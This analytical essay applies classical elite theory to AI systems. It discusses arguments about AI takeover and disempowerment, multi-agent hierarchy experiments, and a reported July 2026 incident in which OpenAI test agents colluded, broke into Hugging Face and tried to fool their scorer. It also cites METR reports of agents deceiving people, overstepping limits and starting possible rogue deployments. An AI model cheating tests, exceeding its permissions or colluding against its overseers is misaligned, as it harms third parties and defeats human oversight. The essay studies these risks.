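Even if an AI system had elite power, people would not automatically have less. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes illegitimate power over others, which always has a losing side, from power to bring about outcomes, which need not have one. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich, and her patients can also do more than before. The argument that humans must lose power if AI gains it mixes these two senses. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money, computers and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power to bring about outcomes, but it does not directly imply anything about power over people.

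Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when he wrote the paper, distinguishes three kinds of loss:

| Loss | What it means |
|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over people |
| Incapacitation | People lose the ability to build good lives, with food, shelter and company |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation |

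Control counts as domination only if it is illegitimate. A good basketball coach tells the players what to do but doesn't dominate them, because they agree to it and benefit from it. The losses can also occur separately. Bales imagines people keeping control of Earth and living well there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, which would leave humanity largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

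AI systems could still harm people while pursuing their goals. They might seek power over people because human labour is useful to them, or because people might shut them down. But this requires systems strong enough to control people and weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and thinks it may not exist. A system might also do better by trading with people than by seeking power over them. Countries often find it cheaper to buy each other's goods than to invade, and if one AI system attacked people, they could fight back with the help of other AI systems.

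Alternatively, AI systems might take land, energy or materials that people need, without any interest in controlling those people. The Goldilocks zone is irrelevant to this risk, but the breadth of a system's goals matters a great deal. In Bales's example, a share-trading system that aims to advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for extra resources, while one that aims to make ever more money, with no limit on when or how, can use any amount.

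Bales lists ten claims behind the case for radical disempowerment, covering AI systems' goals, abilities and circumstances. Not all of them have to be true for the case to hold, but he considers the existing arguments for the strongest ones speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

How well elite theory applies depends on how the harm comes about. AI systems that controlled people for their labour would be a familiar kind of ruling class. A system that took the farmland and ignored the farmers would not be ruling anyone, so a theory about power over others would explain little about it, though the farmers would be no better off. Disenfranchisement would also affect people unequally. If Mosca was right that most people already have very little say in the course of civilisation, human elites would have the most influence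 to lose.

### A fourth actor or an owner's instrument

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems are already centres of power, and treats them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. On this view, something functions as an actor when others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. For example, a bank freezes an account when a fraud-detection program flags a payment, and a job applicant rejected by hiring software never meets the manager. The paper's claim is about how institutions treat these systems, and is meant to hold whether or not the systems are conscious. Courts similarly let companies own property and sign contracts without believing that companies have minds.

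The opposite view is that AI systems remain instruments of their owners. In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) expect most agents to be proxies for people or organisations. The owner switches the agent on, supplies its energy, decides what it may use, takes the benefit and eventually retires it. They also distinguish autonomy as a capability, meaning the ability to decide well alone, from autonomy as a right, meaning permission to allocate resources and carry out decisions. A better model has more of the capability, but its owner decides how much of the right to grant. Yang and Zhai accept that agents designed to survive, with resources of their own, could compete with humans, but they expect such agents to be rare because they would be dangerous and of little economic use.

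The test in *The Digital Gorilla* is too broad. A traffic light would pass it, because drivers organise their behaviour around the light, treat a red signal as a decision and can't override it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues exclude markets because a market has no clear boundary and issues no decisions of its own, but a traffic light has a clear boundary and definite outputs. The test also doesn't specify who must be unable to override the system. When software freezes a customer's account, she can't unfreeze it, but the bank can, and the bank chose how readily the software freezes accounts, so the power over her belongs to the bank.

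The instrument view also has a weakness, because it assumes that owners can take back what they have handed over. As Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out, organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system, train staff to work with it and add other technology that relies on it, until removing it would cause serious disruption. Often nobody can fully explain its decisions either. The owner still has the legal right to overrule the system but may no longer be able to do so in practice. Gradual disempowerment of this kind could give a system control that it never sought. But the system would still have no ends of its own, so it would be more like a bad constitution that nobody can change than a ruler.

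Most present systems fit the instrument view better, because an identifiable person in a position of authority can change what they do. Even if some do count as a fourth actor in society, that wouldn't make them an elite, because ordinary people are one of the other three actors.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of what agents pursue when they ignore the limits their owner has set. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study the agents' messages and written reasoning.

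Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents mainly wanted to pass the test. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would show them how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. The table covers 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, most of which had several motives.

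| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details more generally | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system did this classification, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. They warn that the system may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably.

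The agents fell far short of being an elite by the four criteria. They caused one serious incident, and nobody bargained with them. Most of the agents involved stopped running on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

It is harder to say whether the agents had ends of their own. OpenAI had told them to use only the permitted method, and they recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. They were therefore trying to pass by any available means, which OpenAI hadn't asked for. But this goal was a distorted version of their assigned task. In this they were like a salesman who cheats his employer by inventing orders to meet his target, but who isn't trying to take over the firm.

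Besides cheating for themselves, agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing so that others could learn from the result. A number of them aimed to make the group, which they called the collective, more capable in general. This resembles a group interest, and in Mosca's theory a ruling minority also gets its strength from acting together. One researcher offered a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

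The incident therefore shows agents seeking "power to" on a large scale and against instructions. It doesn't show them seeking lasting power or power over people. This matches what METR (2026) had reported before the attack. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The absence of such a motive in July is only weakly reassuring, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

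The attack also complicates the link between narrow goals and modest behaviour, because hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems to pass a test, which sounds like a narrow goal. Bales can answer that the goal wasn't narrow, since he counts a goal as narrow only if the system doesn't chase tiny increases in its chance of success. An agent with an impossible task and days to spend on it never reaches a point where it has done enough. It may therefore be hard to tell from an agent's instructions whether its goal is narrow in Bales's sense.

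Control is the criterion that could change soonest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. If people could no longer remove a group of rogue agents, governments might have to bargain with it even if its only goal was to pass tests.

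### Legal personhood and property

Legal personhood would allow an AI system to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Elite power doesn't require it, since Ibrahim Pasha was legally the Ottoman sultan's slave while he governed the empire. Personhood also doesn't guarantee power. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two human guardians speak on its behalf. An AI system with guardians might be equally powerless, and the main change would be in the guardians' influence.

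The law has often recognized power that already existed. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that people and public authorities treated companies as actors, negotiating with them, regulating them and holding them to account, and that the legal doctrines of corporate personhood grew out of this practice. If the same happened with AI, legal personhood would be a sign that a system had already been recognized as an actor.

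Property could make more difference, because it affects control. Today an agent's owner can simply take back money he has let it use. If the agent owned the money, he would need a court order, and the police would protect the agent's claim against his. Giving money to an AI system doesn't give it this protection. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to support a chatbot called Truth Terminal, but the law had no way to treat the chatbot as the money's legal owner.

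Anyone who knows the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, so an AI agent that alone knew the key would control the money without legally owning it. But the agent would still have to buy computing power, and the sellers could refuse to deal with it, or a government could order them to refuse.

An AI agent might also act through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American statutes would let a founder create a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. Other lawyers doubt that this would work. Politicians have shown little enthusiasm for AI personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they caused, but the Commission did not take up the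 idea. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person.

Human elites might gain more from AI personhood than AI systems would. A company could move its riskiest work to an agent that was legally separate and had almost no money. The company could still collect fees for the use of its model, but anyone the agent harmed could recover almost nothing by suing. To prevent this, the law would have to make the people who profit from an agent liable for the harm it causes, whatever the agent's legal status.

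### Whether consciousness matters

Membership of the elite, like AI elite agency, doesn't seem to require an inner life. The main doubt is whether a system without one could have ends of its own. Some philosophers, drawing on John Haugeland, hold that a system can't really have goals unless it "gives a damn", which they think requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales replies that future systems might meet that condition, and that the kind of goal-directedness that makes AI power worrying may not require it. That kind of goal-directedness seems enough for elite theory, because rivals predict what a company will do from what it has tried to get before, and they could study an AI system in the same way.

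People's beliefs about consciousness could matter much more. Yang and Zhai suggest that future debates about agents' social standing, and perhaps their civil and property rights, may depend on how self-aware agents seem and how much sympathy the public has for them. If millions of voters thought that a system could suffer, a government would find it hard to switch the system off, and the system would have gained some control without acquiring any computers. A system with its own goals would have reason to encourage this belief, and so would a company that wanted to stop a regulator from shutting down its product.

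Consciousness would also affect whether rule by AI systems was wrong. Bales suggests that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence once such a society existed, though it wouldn't follow that anyone should create one. "Elite" would then be the wrong word for them as a group, because elite theory is about small minorities, and the AI systems' claim to power would rest on being the majority.

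## Hierarchies among AI agents

If AI systems ever outnumbered people, a minority of them might rule the rest. Michels's iron law of oligarchy is supposed to hold for any large organisation, but he based it on the difficulty of getting members together and on the leaders' expertise, and these reasons apply poorly to AI agents. A thousand agents can exchange messages in seconds, and copies of one model all start with the same knowledge. If an elite still forms among identical agents, something other than expertise must be the cause.

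### Who does the work among identical agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran about 98,000 trials with groups of 8 to 512 agents. In the main experiments, every agent was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with the same basic instructions. The groups answered questions, repaired software, made plans and solved reasoning problems, and larger groups got more work. The researchers also varied which agents could communicate with each other. In a chain, each agent communicated only with its neighbours; in a star, all communication went through one central agent; and in a fully connected group, any agent could contact any other.

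Venkatesh and Cui used the term "claim" for each piece of reasoning that an agent put forward. Other agents could revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or delegate further work from it. From more than 1.5 million such events, they calculated the share of the reasoning that came from the most active tenth of agents, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and 1 if a single agent does everything.

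| Agents in the group | Effort from the most active tenth | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 |

Effort became more concentrated as groups grew, as Michels would have predicted. The first row of the table is only a rough guide, because a tenth of eight agents is less than one agent. In the paper's text, the top tenth's share of effort in the largest groups is 24 percentage points above an equal share, but the figures in the table give 19.

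The pattern of communication mattered about as much as size. With GPT-4o-mini, the top tenth of agents did 17 per cent of the work in chains and 32 per cent in stars. The result for stars is unsurprising, since the researchers had put one agent at the centre of each, but the share was also 32 per cent in fully connected groups, where no agent had a special position. More capable models produced more concentration. The share was 25 per cent for GPT-4o-mini across all conditions and 14 per cent for the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B.

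### Preferential attachment

Venkatesh and Cui explain the concentration by preferential attachment, a process in which whatever already has more attention attracts more of it. If x is the number of earlier actions that built on a claim, the chance that an agent picks claim i next is:

chance of picking claim i = x_i^β / (sum of x_j^β over all claims)

The exponent β measures how strongly agents favour busy claims. Suppose there are two claims, and other agents have built on the first ten times and on the second once:

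| β | Chance of picking the busy claim | Chance of picking the quiet claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.16 | 59% | 41% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% |

Venkatesh and Cui's estimate for GPT-4o-mini was 0.16, a weak effect. In the example, the busy claim has had 91 per cent of the activity so far but would have only a 59 per cent chance of attracting the next action. If the agents went on choosing between these two claims, its share would shrink. In a real run, new claims keep appearing and always start with less activity, so older ones keep some advantage, but each run lasted only 20 steps. Effort was more concentrated in the conditions with a higher β, with a correlation of 0.97, but that doesn't establish that one caused the other, because a busier network might raise both.

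*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) gives better evidence of cause, because the experimenters controlled whether agents were exposed to social influence. They repeated a well-known study of musical taste with 13 populations of language-model agents choosing among 48 songs. The Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares averaged 0.446 when the agents chose independently, 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong influence. The study measured the popularity of songs rather than authority among agents, but the same process could make one agent's suggestions dominate just because other agents happened to adopt them first.

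An elite that forms this way would not fit Pareto's theory, since its members are no more capable than the rest of the group. It would not fit Michels's either, because no agent in these groups was indispensable. The agents also kept no memory between runs, so a leading agent lost its position when the task ended.

The concentration was also easy to reduce. In large groups, agents produced new and contradictory claims faster than they combined them, and 68 per cent of the most intense runs failed. When Venkatesh and Cui made the agents merge competing claims once too many had piled up, the busiest agents' share fell and the success rate rose by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on the task and layout. The union members Michels studied had no comparable way to change how their leaders worked.

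### Being central and having power over others

The term "intellectual elite" overstates the standing of the agents that did the most work. An agent is central in a conversation if others often mention it, answer it or build on what it wrote, but that alone doesn't give it power over them. In a ministry, the same measure might pick out overworked clerks who have little authority.

Agents post very unequally on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) measured a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for how much each agent posted, compared with 0.47 for people on Reddit. One agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found almost the same figure and noted that it exceeds the Gini coefficient for income in practically every country. But the comparison with income is weak evidence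 about power, because posting takes an agent no effort and the people who set up these agents can tell them how often to post.

Attention is closer to influence, and by one measure it was even more unequal. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes, and suggested that language models may defer to popular accounts because people do so in the models' training text. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all interactions. Yet *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) concluded that no agents gained lasting authority. These findings are compatible because attention can be very unequal every day while the agents that receive it keep changing. That would be an extremely fast version of Pareto's circulation of elites.

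Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, separated office from centrality more directly. Groups of 8 or 20 agents harvested a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. In each group with elections, four agents with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed policies to win votes. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted more than twice as long.

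Voters usually chose candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes at all. But other agents referred to competitive candidates in discussions almost as often as to group-minded ones. The average scores were 63 and 83, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few runs. An agent could lose every election and still take a full part in the conversation. The winners had little power over others, since they could recommend a harvesting limit but couldn't enforce it.

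### Managers who can punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave some agents real power over others. Five agents played a game for 20 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. An agent got back only 0.32 of each token it contributed, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing. But if all five contributed everything, each would earn 32 tokens. A manager could see each agent's contribution, and for every token the manager spent, it could give an agent three tokens or take three away. In many versions, the agents elected the manager every five rounds.

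Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 contributed 16 per cent of the time without a manager and always contributed with one. However, the agents in the groups with a manager could also talk to each other, and talking alone had raised Grok's rate to 95 per cent in another experiment. A fairer comparison is between groups of mixed models that could talk both with and without a manager. Removing the manager lowered the contribution rate by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Alibaba's Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, and by only 0.5 points in the group without it. The manager's power to punish therefore changed behaviour, but mainly in groups with an uncooperative agent.

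The elections look more like something Michels described. Groups made up of one model never replaced their first manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. The incumbents won without being especially popular because the other agents split their votes. An incumbent that votes for itself needs only one more vote if the remaining three go to different candidates. A runoff between the top two might have removed some incumbents, though whether they should have been removed is unclear, because nearly every agent in the mixed groups was contributing.

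Paying the manager five tokens a round led Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok to start offering private deals for votes, which Claude and Qwen had already been doing without pay. Both sides honoured only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace. Agents that break most of their promises to one another would find it hard to form Mosca's organised minority. But these were older models, and each set-up had only five trials. The agents were also told to maximise their own earnings, so the game shows how they pursue a selfish goal, not whether they would adopt one.

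### How far the results follow from the rules

Experimenters often create the leaders they study. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), the instructions named one player as the leader. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes a shifting hierarchy among 9 to 25 agents, but acknowledges that the experiment's visible rankings and follower counts may have produced the hierarchy.

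This problem is greatest in simulations whose agents follow fixed rules and use no language model. The best known in this debate is from Monasterio Astobiza's *Do AI agents trump human agency?* (2025). It has four types of agent: cooperators support the group, defectors pursue their own gain, super-reciprocators amplify cooperation, and free riders live off others' efforts. Monasterio Astobiza varied crowding, resources and the stress on agents, and tracked 12 measures of their behaviour. A blog post about the work, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, describes a population of 157,000 agents, but the paper's abstract gives 157,097 as the number of iterations, so the number of agents is unclear.

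Agents reached a consensus easily when the density was below 0.4 and split into competing groups when it was above 0.8. Cooperation lasted only if the resource setting was at least 6. A measure of behavioural convergence stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 throughout. Agreement broke down under moderate stress and returned under high stress, but with less variety among the agents.

Monasterio Astobiza built free riders into the simulation, so their existence is not a finding. The thresholds are findings of a kind, since it can be hard to predict where a set of rules will lead, but they are only about these rules. A 6 on the simulation's resource scale doesn't correspond to any quantity of food, money or computing power. Monasterio Astobiza warns in the abstract that the patterns come from simple rules and not from intelligence. The simulation can't answer the question in the paper's title, because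 the agents never compete with people. The paper also reports no measure of rank or leadership, so despite the simulation's size, it offers no evidence for or against Michels.

*From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) does study rank, in another rule-based simulation. Its agents search for food together, and those with higher standing become leaders more often. Leading brings them more influence and a larger return, which raises their standing again. Such rules naturally produce a stable hierarchy, so the model can show how quickly one forms, but not whether real AI agents would treat each other this way.

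### Whether competition favours selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition could produce AI systems that seek power even if most developers don't want them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

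He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He uses "selfish" to describe behavior that helps an agent spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything.

For the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI agents can easily meet all three. Companies build different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Small advantages compound. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are willing to break the law when they won't get caught, and companies copy them 10 per cent more in each generation than law-abiding agents. After 50 generations, they would make up 54 per cent of the total.

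One objection is that developers choose which agents to copy. Dogs also meet Lewontin's three conditions, and thousands of years of selection by people have made them friendlier than wolves. Meeting the conditions means that selection will take place, but doesn't determine which traits it will favour. Hendrycks replies that developers are under competitive pressure. If a careful company's agents never break the law and a careless company's agents sometimes do so profitably, the careless company will grow and others will copy it. In his view, building some safe systems would not be enough, because less altruistic ones would outcompete them.

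That reply is convincing about harm to outsiders, because a company may well prefer an agent that deceives its competitors, but less so about agents that deceive the company itself, which any buyer would want to avoid. Such competition would favour agents that serve their owners ruthlessly, and so strengthen human elites without creating an AI elite, except where owners can't see what the agents do. If developers reward agents for passing tests, they may select agents that are good at cheating, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests. Laws can also change which agents spread. If fines and lost contracts led companies to copy law-breaking agents 10 per cent less than others, those agents would fall from 1 per cent of the total to less than 0.01 per cent over the same 50 generations.

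### A united or a divided AI elite

Casas-Klett thinks people would be safer after an elite singularity if the AI systems in charge were rivals. Seyedin and colleagues' elections offer weak evidence that using different models would help. Only mixed groups ever changed their manager, but that could easily be luck. If groups of one model replaced managers at the same rate as mixed groups, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance of seeing no change in their 27 elections, even assuming the elections were independent. In all four changes, Claude and Grok took the post from each other, so the other models in those groups never held it.

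Casas-Klett also expects AI systems to merge because they can share what they learn. Venkatesh and Cui's results are evidence against copies of one model automatically acting as one, because their identical agents produced more contradictions than they could reconcile. The agents in the July attack did cooperate on a large scale, but they shared a much stronger motive than agents checking each other's reasoning. Whether copies unite probably depends more on their goal than on how similar they are.

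Hendrycks's argument implies that a divided AI elite is more likely than a united one, at least at first. Selection depends on competition among many different agents, and he expects AI to develop that way. If one system or alliance defeated all the others, much of the competition that had favoured selfish agents would end, but the winner would already have the traits that had helped it win.

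## Which elite theories depend on human agency

Elite theory is harder to apply to AI than natural selection, which Hendrycks could apply without changing its terms. Elite theorists wrote about people and seldom said which of their arguments depended on human traits. A committee of five reaches agreement faster than one of five hundred, whether its members are officials or programs. But the argument that ruling families decline because clever fathers have dull sons depends on biological reproduction.

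So the theories need checking premise by premise. The test is to find the premise that does most of the explaining in each theory, and ask whether it holds for any organised minority or only for a human one. An imaginary housing ministry makes this easier. It employs a minister, 10 directors, 200 managers and 2,000 clerks and inspectors. AI agents, all running on one company's model, take over the work in five steps:

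| Step | What the agents do | Officials left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advise everyone | 2,211 |
| 2 | Replace the clerks and inspectors | 211 |
| 3 | Replace the managers | 11 |
| 4 | Replace the directors, though the minister can still overrule them | 1 |
| 5 | Decide everything, because the minister can no longer overrule them | 1, in name only |

The agents only advise at step 1, carry out other people's decisions at steps 2 and 3, and make decisions themselves at steps 4 and 5.

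### Mosca's organised minority

RealClearHistory's *Even Democracy Breeds Power-Hungry Rulers* (2021) quotes Mosca's best-known phrases, the "organized minority" that rules and the "unorganized majority" that obeys. His premise is that small groups coordinate more easily. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand form 499,500, so a group ten times larger may need about a hundred times as many conversations.

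None of this is specific to humans. A large group can avoid most of the conversations if everyone talks to one coordinator, but the coordinator then gains power over the rest. This is how majorities that organise end up with a ruling minority of their own. At step 1, if tenants have advisers as good as the minister's, an agent could coordinate them. They would escape Mosca's rule only if that agent served all of them and nobody else controlled it.

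Mosca needed a second premise to explain why a whole class rules and not just one man. In *Elementi di scienza politica*, the Italian original of *The Ruling Class*, he contrasted large states with a tribe of fifty or a hundred people, where the strongest and most cunning male can easily impose himself on the others. One man can't physically do that in a society of millions, where hundreds of others are potentially as able and energetic as he is. The head of a state therefore needs "a numerous class to enforce respect for his orders" (quoted in Sublation Magazine). He can punish individual members of this class, but he can't quarrel with all of it or do away with it.

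At step 3 the minister has dismissed the numerous class. His orders reach every tenant and builder in the country without passing through anyone who might object, much as a chief's orders reach everyone in a small tribe, so Mosca's reason for expecting a class to rule no longer holds. The minister still depends on the company that supplies the model. Part of the numerous class may therefore have moved to that company, but it would be far smaller than the class he dismissed.

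If the agents take over completely, as at step 5, they could be an organised minority, provided they share an aim. Mosca's account of how ruling classes decline would apply to them less well. He rejected the theory that rulers owe their position to inherited superiority. If that were true, he argued, their descendants would become "better and better fitted to rule" and nobody could ever displace them, which history contradicts. Very clever people often have children of mediocre talent, but a developer can build each new model on everything the last one could do, so the outcome Mosca treated as absurd becomes possible.

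If society came to need different abilities, an AI elite might survive by retraining, which the Venetian nobility couldn't do. Or a rival company might train a suitable model first, and one set of agents would then replace another for roughly the reason Mosca gave.

### Pareto's talents and temperaments

Pareto's theory depends much more on human nature, because it explains the history of elites by their members' different temperaments and eventual deaths. In a chapter reprinted in Dhamma's *The circulation of the élites* (2025), the American writer James Burnham argued that an elite would stay the same if each member who died were replaced by someone of the same type. He thought societies change when the mix of types at the top changes.

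In the usual sequence, lions come to power through war or revolution. Foxes gradually replace them, because peace rewards cunning, and then fall to an enemy more willing to use force. This cycle depends on Pareto's claim that few people are good at both cunning and force. The clever rise into the elite and lose the ability to fight. Those left below can fight, but they lack the skill to take advantage of it until a dissatisfied member of the elite leads them. Pareto conceded that if the rulers combined intelligence with force, their dominion "would be perpetual".

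AI agents don't have to make that trade-off. The same model could bargain patiently with a builder in one conversation and direct a mass eviction in another, and its developer could change its temperament with a software update. Once agents have replaced the directors at step 4, Pareto's theory gives no reason to expect lions to replace the ministry's foxes.

His theory has problems before that. At step 1, officials who share an adviser will perform more alike, so a high mark on Pareto's ten-point scale partly measures the model's ability. At step 2, the ministry stops hiring the clerks from whom it used to pick its directors. Pareto would expect able outsiders to accumulate and the directors to get worse. Burnham's example is Sparta, which closed its citizen class to outsiders, declined in numbers and quality, and lost the battle of Leuctra to Thebes, a city it had long considered second-rate.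 But from step 3, the ministry's work depends mainly on its AI agents, so mediocre directors could preside over it for decades without the collapse that Pareto's theory predicts. The outsiders would be just as frustrated, but only eleven insiders would remain who might change sides to lead them.

A defender of Pareto could reply that language models learn from human writing and may pick up human instincts from it. Pareto thought much behaviour was "non-logical", meaning that sentiment drives it and people supply reasons afterwards. The socialist critic Irving Howe (1944) called this a restatement of the old theory of human nature. If AI models have absorbed some of that nature, Pareto's theory might partly apply to them. However, Pareto believed that a society's basic sentiments change little and slowly, whereas a developer can retrain a model in weeks. Whether retraining counted as a circulation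 of the elite would then depend on what the developer changed. By Burnham's reasoning, a new version with the same dispositions would be no more significant than the death of one member of an elite.

### Michels's indispensable leaders

Michels gave three main reasons why leaders escape control: they know more than the members, the members want someone to lead them, and leaders become attached to their posts. AI agents affect each of these differently.

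Expertise becomes a somewhat weaker source of power as soon as agents give advice. The league of Italian farm workers that controlled its chief so closely also opened its accounts to every member, partly so that anyone could learn bookkeeping and take over. Few organisations have the patience for that, but with a good adviser, a new minister could understand in a day a budget that only the directors used to understand, and a tenants' group could check it too. By step 3, everything the managers knew is in a system that any new director can question, so no particular director is hard to replace. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Michels* (2020) argues that Michels exaggerated how much organisations depend on particular leaders even without AI, since leaders also need followers and an established organisation can outlast several changes of leader.

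Members' wish for a leader would probably last longer. Michels thought the masses had "an immense need for direction and guidance", and he estimated that only between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters joined their local branch, and that far fewer attended meetings regularly. Having an agent that can explain the budget doesn't make members ask about it. Those who do ask may transfer their trust from the director to the agent, like the novices who pasted in a task and accepted whatever came back. The company that supplies the agents would then have some of the influence that party leaders once had.

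Attachment to office is the most human of the three. Michels wrote that a delegate who has served for some time "ends by regarding that office as his own property". If members resist, he threatens to resign. In 1864 a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, said he would step down unless the association protected him from such friction, and it expelled the member. Bismarck repeatedly made the same threat to his emperor.

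Such threats work because the organisation can't quickly find a substitute. An agent that threatened to resign as a director would achieve nothing, since the ministry could start another copy within a minute. But if the company threatened to withdraw the model, it would be in Lassalle's position, because the ministry would lose all its directors at once.

How much of Michels's theory survives depends on which cause of oligarchy he considered fundamental. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* describes him as dissatisfied with explanations based on motives and more interested in the constraints that organisations face. His own conclusion, however, attributes oligarchy partly to psychology, because power changes the people who hold it, and still more to the technical needs of the organisation.

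On that reading, his theory fails at the middle steps but applies again at the end. At step 3 any director is easy to replace, so knowledge no longer explains why the directors rule. At step 5 nobody can check the agents' decisions or remove them without stopping the ministry's work. The agents as a group would be more indispensable than any party secretary was, even without ambition.

### Mills's posts

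Mills located power in the post, and the holder of a post need not be a person, so his theory applies best to the ministry. At step 1 nobody has lost a post, so he would expect the same people to rule. At steps 2 and 3 the eleven remaining posts become more powerful, because each director commands agents directly and no longer has to persuade twenty managers. At step 4 the agents acquire the directors' posts and the power that comes with them, as far as the minister lets them use it, and at step 5 they hold the command post.

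AI agents make it harder to tell where the command posts are. A minister who keeps the title but can't change the agents' instructions has lost what made the office powerful. The command post may now belong to a manager at the AI company who decides when to update the model. A researcher following Mills could still find this manager by looking for the position from which someone makes the important decisions, but the ministry's organisation chart wouldn't show it.

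Mills also used shared backgrounds and personal ties to explain why people at the top of different hierarchies act together. They had gone to similar schools, belonged to the same clubs, moved between the same jobs and, he observed, tended to "marry one another". AI agents have no such ties. If the army, the treasury and the largest banks all used one model, their agents might still reach similar judgements, but because of their shared training. Predicting how they would use their power would require studying that training, much as Mills studied the boarding schools of New England.

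### Higley and Pakulski on trust between elites

The political scientist John Higley and the sociologist Jan Pakulski also define elites by position, but they pay more attention to how rival elites treat one another. In their view, democracy is stable only where the main elites trust each other enough to accept defeat. Elites can reach that level of trust through an elite settlement, a bargain in which enemies agree to stop trying to destroy each other. Higley developed the idea of settlements with Michael Burton in the 1980s.

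Poland's change of regime in 1989 fits the description. In December 1981 the communist government had imposed martial law and interned thousands of members of the trade union Solidarity. Early in 1989 the two sides held round-table talks, and their leaders dealt with the hardest points in private at a villa outside Warsaw. Solidarity then won 99 of the 100 seats in a new Senate, and the communists let one of its advisers become prime minister. They would have been much less willing if they had expected to go to prison.

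The more a losing party gains by staying in power, the more it must trust the winners before it will leave. Suppose a governing party has lost an election, and staying on by force is worth 40 to it. Leaving is worth 60 if the winners keep their word and let it compete again, but nothing if they don't. The party will leave only if it thinks they are at least 67 per cent likely (40/60) to keep their word. If AI agents have replaced officials who might have refused to help the party stay, staying might be worth 50, and the party would need to be 83 per cent sure. If staying were worth more than 60, the party would stay however much it trusted the winners.

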